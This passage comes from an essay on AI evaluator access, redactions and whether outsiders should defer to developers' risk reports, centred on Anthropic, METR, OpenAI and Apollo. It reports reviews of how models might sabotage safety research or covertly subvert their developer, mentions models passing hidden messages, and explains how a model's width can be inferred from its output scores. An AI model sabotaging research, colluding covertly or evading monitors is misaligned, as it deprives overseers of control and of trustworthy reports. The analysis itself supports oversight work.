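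A "danger" verdict doesn't lose value in this way. If the insider only changes results towards "safe", a "danger" verdict raises the outsider's estimate from 20 to 69 percent for any value of f, as long as the insider sometimes gives one. Outsiders can therefore mostly trust a company's warnings while giving less weight to its reassurances, unless the company might profit from sounding alarming.

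A company can turn results in its favor without lying. It may rerun a test that gave a bad result and keep the better one, or look for errors only in answers it doesn't like. Anthropic followed up with the five staff whose answers implied more risk and not with those whose answers implied less. The follow-ups may have removed real misunderstandings, and METR saw no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five. But rechecking just the alarming answers can only make the results more reassuring. Following up with a few of the other eleven staff would have taken little effort and avoided this problem.

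### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report is a milder example of incomplete reporting. The company had set an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In the public version, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

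The public phrase was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private central estimate was just under two. If that estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low, there was almost an even chance of being over the threshold, unless the estimate was extremely precise. Anthropic thought it was more likely too high, which makes the chance somewhat smaller. Still, few readers of the public phrase would have guessed that the chance was anywhere near a half. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

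The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and the public version included a warning about confidence, so it would be unfair to say the company turned a "danger" result into a "safe" one. But readers most needed to know how close the company was to its threshold. Anthropic had the evidence and seems to have reasoned about it carefully, but readers of the public version lost most of the benefit because of how the company rounded.

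In November, METR's view was that the mid-July models posed a low risk but had plausibly crossed this threshold. Those judgments are consistent, since an early warning should come before the risk is high. But they mean that METR and Anthropic could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a warning was due, and the public wording would have hidden that disagreement.

How much a reviewer can catch depends on what the company shows them. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Reviewers who see only the document can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, but not whether the company has described its records fully.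 The November review also drew on extensive unpublished data, so its reviewers could compare the company's account with its evidence.

The redactions prevented the public from making that comparison, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A reader who trusts METR on this is still deferring, but to METR instead of the developer. Goldman's checks therefore apply to METR too. It has less of a conflict of interest than a developer because it took no payment for the study, although it needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access.

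### Credit for showing the evidence

Anthropic supplied the material for much of this criticism. For the May review, it gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, an internal review of its report and some results of its monitoring for signs of faster research. During the earlier review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared five passages missing from the public version. METR knew about the missing survey answer only because Anthropic told it. In August, Anthropic published some embarrassing findings unprompted, and The Next Web noted that the company also downgraded its February verdict because of the gap in its bioweapon filters.

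Mowshowitz, who disputes many of the August report's arguments, expected some mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic described but did not expect the company to disclose them all. This openness is a reason to assume a low f for Anthropic. The evidence is limited because, as Mowshowitz recognised, it depends on the company not having silently left out the worst mistakes.

Openness can also make a company look worse than its more secretive rivals. Outsiders know about the faulty survey and the private estimate because Anthropic let METR see them, and they know far less about surveys at companies that share nothing. A government that trusted the developer with the fewest known faults would reward secrecy. It would do better to ask first how much each company has let outsiders check, and then how serious the discovered faults are.

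### If outsiders judge worse

An advocate of deference could accept all of this and reply that outsiders' own judgments may be even worse. The numbers from the reporting example give this reply some support. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and compare the insider with an honest outsider whose test is right only 70 percent of the time.

| Whose verdict | Dangerous models called safe | Harmless models called dangerous | Correct verdicts |
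|---|---|---|---|
| Honest insider | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| Insider who turns half of "danger" results | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Honest outsider | 6 | 24 | 70 |

The insider who hides half the bad news still gives more correct verdicts than the honest outsider, so anyone who follows Zagzebski and wants only the best chance of a true belief should prefer the insider. But this insider also declares more than half of the dangerous models safe. If missing a dangerous model is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, the outsider's verdicts do less harm in total. The ratio is surely higher than four for models that could cause a catastrophe, although false alarms also do harm when they hold back useful medicine or software.

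A government can combine both verdicts instead of choosing between them. If the insider who reports half of the dangerous results as safe calls a model safe and the outsider calls it dangerous, the combined chance of danger is 25 percent, up from the original 20 percent. If the insider is known to be honest, the same disagreement gives only 6 percent. These figures assume that the insider's and outsider's errors are independent, which is doubtful when the outsider uses the insider's data. Raz's warning about weighing badly also applies. Still, the outsider's weaker evidence is clearly useful, and a government would waste it by relying on the insider's verdict alone.

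Real outsiders sometimes judge worse than insiders. Greenblatt and METR's staff underestimated the speedup at Anthropic even though insiders had been warning of it publicly, as Mowshowitz noted. These outsiders seem to have discounted the warnings, which the example gives them little reason to do. Their caution is understandable, since claims of fast progress also flatter a company, but it made them less accurate than the companies.

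People can also use distrust as an excuse to ignore tests altogether. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes trusting evaluations and ignoring them as the two obvious ways to fail. Many people have wrongly insisted that AI would not match humans at some task, and some of them kept looking for reasons to dismiss the test results. An outsider who dismissed every company result as marketing would make the same mistake.

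The other part of the reply is that checking takes time. METR began its review of the February section on March 6 and was still exchanging versions with Anthropic on April 27. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models almost four months later, on November 5, when Anthropic already had better ones. If a government waits for a reliable independent verdict on a model, that model may no longer matter much by the time the verdict arrives.

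For an urgent decision, then, the company's own assessment may be the only one available, and a government should use it. If a developer warns that a new model can break into hospital networks, health officials should act that day. They can be slower to rely on a reassurance that a model is safe, especially for decisions they couldn't reverse, such as letting a model run critical systems that have no backup. Acting on a company's rating for a few weeks while others check it is not deference in Raz's sense, because the government keeps its own reasons and can change its mind.

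Some of the delay is avoidable. METR started its formal review of the February section only after Anthropic had issued the report, whereas for the 2025 pilot report Anthropic had shared drafts, including an unredacted one. A reviewer who sees the draft and the evidence early can publish an opinion much sooner after the company publishes its own. Other governments would then have both judgments when they needed them.

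## What secrecy protects and who can lift it

A reviewer can see a company's evidence early only if the company agrees to show it. Companies have several reasons to refuse, and some are good. But even a good reason not to publish a record may not justify withholding it from a vetted evaluator, meaning someone whose background the company has checked and who has signed an enforceable confidentiality agreement.

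### Five reasons for keeping evidence secret

| Danger of disclosure | Typical records | Reason to withhold from the public? | Reason to withhold from a vetted evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Weights, details of the company's security | Yes | Only a reason not to hand over copies |
| Help to attackers | Ways round safeguards, software flaws | Yes, until someone fixes the problem | No |
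| Help to rival developers | Training methods, estimates of algorithmic progress | Often | Seldom, unless the evaluator also works with rivals |
| Loss of trade secrets and private data | Customer records, legal advice, prices | Yes | Yes, if the records have no bearing on risk |
| Embarrassment | Missed warnings, failed tests | No | No |

Theft is the most serious of these dangers because whoever copies a model's weights can run the model without safeguards, and the company can't get the copy back. An evaluator can usually do the necessary tests on the company's own machines, so preventing theft doesn't usually require limiting what the evaluator learns.

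Evaluators often most need the records that would also help attackers. Someone judging whether a filter would stop a bioweapons request should know how earlier testers got past it. The public can wait for those details until the company has repaired the filter. US agencies similarly withheld details this month when they announced weaknesses in current encryption without naming the affected systems.

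The danger of helping rivals is harder to judge, because a company can describe the same secret as a safety matter or as a commercial one. If publishing a training method would speed up every developer, and faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, then secrecy protects the public as well as the company's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic published their training curves in late 2026 even though this hurt their competitive position, so companies sometimes decide that the public interest outweighs this danger.

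Keeping safety work from rivals can also make everyone less safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what is public. A researcher who wants to copy another company's monitoring system has to work from its papers and system cards, which usually leave out the practical details. Ideally, a company would publish how it monitors its models but not how it makes them more capable, although some records would reveal both.

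A company's wish to avoid embarrassment doesn't justify withholding information from anyone, though it may be part of the motive even when the company gives a better reason. Charnock and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation among the possible drawbacks of giving evaluators deeper access. That damage hurts the company, but the public benefits from learning that a model behaved badly.

### Sharing access without releasing the model

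Evaluators can use many of a model's internals without holding its weights. Under what researchers call structured access, the evaluator sends instructions through a controlled interface, and the company runs them on its own computers and returns only the results. The evaluator might ask for the model's activations on a thousand prompts, or have the model trained further on new examples.

The results can still reveal part of a model's design. A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed table to produce a score for every entry in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only h independent ways. Someone who collects full sets of scores for more than h prompts can count those ways to find h, which is roughly the model's width. A company can make this harder by capping queries or returning fewer scores, but that also makes the tester's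 measurements noisier.

Two newer tools, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, could reveal less. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator can test a company's model without either side seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true, for example that a dataset excludes certain files, without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think both need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to run. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

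The methods for sharing sensitive documents are older and simpler. Other industries let auditors read them in a room on the company's premises, with an escort, an account that expires automatically and a log of every file they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise records too sensitive for any auditor to read. That would work only if the auditors had reason to trust the system, which would be hard to establish if the company under audit had built it.

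A company can also start with narrow access and widen it as an evaluator proves reliable. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 report under terms that let Anthropic veto or cut SecureBio's findings. SecureBio still received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access after the next review, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

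### Levels of access and levels of assurance

In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales for this kind of arrangement. Charnock and colleagues rank what the evaluator receives and match each level to a phrase in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define in practical terms.

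| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

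AL1, or black-box access, is more useful than it sounds because it can include the model's written reasoning and a version that doesn't refuse requests. It also carries little risk of theft, but a dishonest evaluator could misuse the version without refusals, for example to plan a cyberattack.

Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators get anywhere from no time with a model before release to more than 20 working days. A longer test lets evaluators find and fix mistakes in their own methods, but it takes up the company's staff time and may delay the release.

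Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence that a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. At the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend this level for frontier AI in general, but recommend that the leading companies aim soon for the second, at which auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company as well as its models. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

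An evaluation can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An evaluator with white-box access to a model might give readers little assurance about the company, because the danger could lie in another model or in how staff respond to alarms. OpenAI's staff overlooked warning signs in the company's logs before the Hugging Face breach, and even full access to the finished model would not have revealed that.

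Brundage and colleagues also propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. The public might see only a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text.

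### How much sharing adds to the risk of a leak

Every additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If n people know it and each has a chance p of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that 500 employees know a secret and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 4.9 percent. Adding six evaluators who are as careful as the staff would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the total would be 5.4 percent. If the company instead showed the secret to fifteen people who were each a hundred times as likely to leak as an employee, the total would be 18 percent. How likely the newcomers are to leak therefore matters much more than whether they come from outside.

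If only five employees know a secret, sharing it with six equally careful evaluators would more than double the chance of a leak, though only from about 0.05 to 0.11 percent. A company has the best case for refusing to share information when very few of its staff know it and it would be extremely valuable to a thief.

Evaluators can also lose secrets through weak computer security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was lost in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator who works on the developer's own hardware avoids much of this danger because the records need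 not reach the evaluator's systems.

Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is harder to prevent because the experience that helps them compare companies also exposes them to that know-how.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff members roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, including company hardware, desks and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. Unlike testers who receive only a finished model, the METR team can watch models during training and see how safeguards perform.

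Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. An advocate of deference would have to explain why a company with the best possible evidence thinks this gap can and should be narrowed.

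Anthropic still withholds customer data, confidential legal advice and details of its models' architecture. It argues that architectural details are rarely relevant to risk and that it would be especially damaging if an evaluator who also works with other companies accidentally revealed them. Staff can share architectural details with explicit approval when they judge that the details matter. The six are also kept separate from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

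Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, the company decides what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish anything. In the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, though the company can demand the removal of certain kinds of information. The evaluator can say publicly whether those cuts were reasonable. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which has the same publication rights as the middle tier and access like an employee's.

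EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that under these terms Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the protected categories. METR can't restore a passage it thinks Anthropic wrongly cut. It can only tell readers that something is missing and what level of access METR had.

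Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But those examiners get their authority from the state, and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR works under contract and with the company's permission. Anthropic describes its decision as voluntary and says that all frontier companies should do the same. It aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

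Funding for evaluators is already awkward. Anthropic requires them to be financially independent of the companies they assess, and thinks a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay them. Neither source of money exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

### Depending on a company's goodwill

In February and March 2026, METR ran a voluntary pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This is reassuring, but a company can also influence a voluntary study by declining to join, refusing a request or withdrawing part of the work, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

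In its November study, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. METR did criticise the redactions, but readers can't know whether an evaluator under this pressure has softened a sentence or postponed a harder question.

An evaluator can partly protect itself by disclosing the terms of its review. METR opens its reports with a summary of who could redact the text, whether they did, and whether its conclusions depended on anything that is missing. In the summary for Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed no conclusions while the company reviewed the text. Sixteen days later, METR published its study of research speed, from which Anthropic had cut most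 of the best evidence. METR had to rely more on its reputation in November, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the October review.

The October review also shows that leaving passages out of a company's report can make the public version more reassuring than the full one. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which contained real examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier than the public version suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. It recommended publishing four of the missing pieces of information. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not the company's safeguards or training.

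OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for a first round of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's access.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, although an embarrassing record may also be confidential. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

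Another condition lets Apollo publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing rumours as fact, but staff sometimes know things that no report has recorded. If Apollo had been at OpenAI in May and heard that models were leaving each other messages, it would have needed to find the messages in the logs or persuade OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers at least know where to look.

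By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), this could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them. If so, a report that finds no subversion would be weak evidence that there was none.

### A parliamentary committee asks for METR's full report

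METR's study of Anthropic led to a direct test of who may see redacted evidence. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR added a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information that had been removed.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the complete text of the METR safety report. The company had until December 4 to supply it or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

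Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White gave this one explanation for all the redactions. White also admitted in the letter, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

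Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it privately to a committee that scrutinises AI developers. Byrne added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because White gives reasons only against publication. A parliamentary committee does not train frontier models, so giving it a copy would help a rival only if someone leaked it. White does not discuss leaks in the letter or explain why a confidential copy would be too dangerous.

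White could have pointed out that METR's team works under an enforceable contract, whereas parliamentary privilege protects what MPs say in Parliament. Anthropic would therefore have little recourse if an MP disclosed a secret there. White could also have pointed out that few committees have the equipment to guard a document that foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and that the committee might struggle to interpret the evidence, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

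But these arguments favour sharing the report more carefully rather than withholding it. The company could let two or three advisers with security clearance, such as specialists from the AI Security Institute, read the report in a guarded room and then brief the committee on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion. The MPs would learn whether they had reason to doubt METR without learning anything useful to a competitor.

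### Governments that have to ask

Britain's institute also depends on permission. It could test Mythos Preview while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still asking for access, perhaps because the institute already had a working relationship with Anthropic.

In September, the White House asked developers to let US agencies test new models before the British institute did. That month, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The timing alone does not prove that the request was the reason. Testing second can still do harm, because outside testers often get only a few days before a release. If a US agency uses most of those days, the British institute may have to wait until the model is public to test it.

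The British government gave a more positive account in December, when Chris Elmore, answering a written parliamentary question for the Foreign Office, said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). That could be true even if Anthropic or another company withheld one of its models. Elmore didn't specify which models the institute had tested or how many days it had with them.

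The legal rights of different governments are uneven.

| Government | What it can obtain | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests under a federal framework that is largely unpublished | Voluntary agreement, backed by the power to restrict exports |
| California | Regular summaries of the risks from models used internally | A state law, SB 53 |
| United Kingdom | Tests before release, when the developer agrees | Voluntary agreement |
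| European Union | Access to models on the EU market, on request by the Commission | The AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Most other countries | Usually what the public gets | None |

The EU has the strongest legal position in this table. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask for access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can fine a company that refuses. Its position is weaker for models that never reach the European market. Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally, was probably outside the Act's reach, though outsiders knew least about models of this kind.

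The code of practice also promises independent evaluators "appropriate" access, but what counts as appropriate is negotiable. If Charnock and colleagues are right that AL1 access, which lets evaluators send questions to a model and read the answers, counts as "best practice", a company could argue that this was enough. The Commission would have to insist on more for a model much more capable than its predecessors.

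California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and whether they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to give any evaluator access. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own security, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the stated reason was honest, which METR's readers cannot currently do.

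The main uncertainty about the United States is what its officials examine. If the unpublished testing framework limits what companies may share with foreign governments, American officials would decide how much their allies know, and those allies would have to judge whether to rely on American assurances.

### The circularity objection

When an insider with secret evidence asks for deference, the argument goes in a circle:

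1. Outsiders should defer to the insider because they lack the evidence needed to judge.
2. They lack the evidence because the insider has chosen to withhold it.
3. So the insider's claim to deference rests on the insider's own choice.

Courts have long been wary of arguments like this. If one side deliberately withholds a document, a judge or jury may in some circumstances assume that it would have hurt that side's case. The rule discourages people from benefiting from gaps in the evidence that they created.

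Even if the objection is right that insiders aren't entitled to deference, their judgment may still be accurate. A doctor who refuses to show a patient an X-ray has still seen it, and the patient hasn't. If the patient must decide within the hour, the doctor's opinion may be the best available. But the patient can reasonably say that the remedy for not knowing what the X-ray shows is to see it, or to let another doctor see it.

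Secrecy is more damaging in a young science. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Readers of a good report should have to trust only that the investigators are not lying, not that they made the right decisions on difficult scientific questions. In an established field, people can accept a laboratory's short answer because others have tested the method many times. Nobody has tested methods for estimating catastrophic AI risk that way, so the reasoning and evidence need to be open to criticism.

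The same objection applies to host states. If US officials restricted what companies could show an allied government, they could not then cite that government's ignorance as proof that it should follow their judgment.

An insider can reply that a company keeps its weights secret to stop thieves, and that outsiders' ignorance is a side effect. If so, the argument is no longer circular, because its second step no longer describes an attempt to gain authority. Intelligence agencies make the same case when they warn of a threat without naming their source.

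This reply succeeds only if the insider can connect each secret to a specific harm. "Commercially sensitive" is too broad, because it covers both a formula that would save a competitor a year and a figure that would only disappoint investors. The insider must also show that the harm would occur even if only a vetted outsider saw the material under supervision. Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's public report broadly meet the first requirement, since estimates of algorithmic progress could plausibly help other developers. They do not justify withholding the evidence from every outsider, because Anthropic had already shown it to METR.

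The insider also has to apply the same rule to good and bad news. Suppose that a share b of a company's evidence is unfavourable. The company withholds all of that, along with a share g of the favourable evidence. The chance that any given withheld item is unfavourable is

b / (b + (1 − b)g)

If b is 30 percent and the company withholds everything, the chance is also 30 percent, and outsiders learn nothing from the secrecy. The chance rises to 46 percent if the company withholds half of the favourable evidence, and to 81 percent if it withholds only a tenth. So when a company publishes most of its reassuring results and cites confidentiality for the rest, outsiders have good reason to suspect the rest. An evaluator who has seen everything can estimate g, even if the contents have to remain secret.

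It also matters who applies these tests. If the company alone decides what counts as a legitimate secret, outsiders have to trust its judgment about secrecy before they can evaluate its judgment about risk. METR's right to comment on redactions partly addresses this problem, because METR can tell the public if it thinks a cut was unreasonable. This works less well for information that METR never sees. Anthropic doesn't share its models' architecture with METR because, it says, the architecture rarely bears on risk. That may well be true, but METR would need to know something about the architecture to check.
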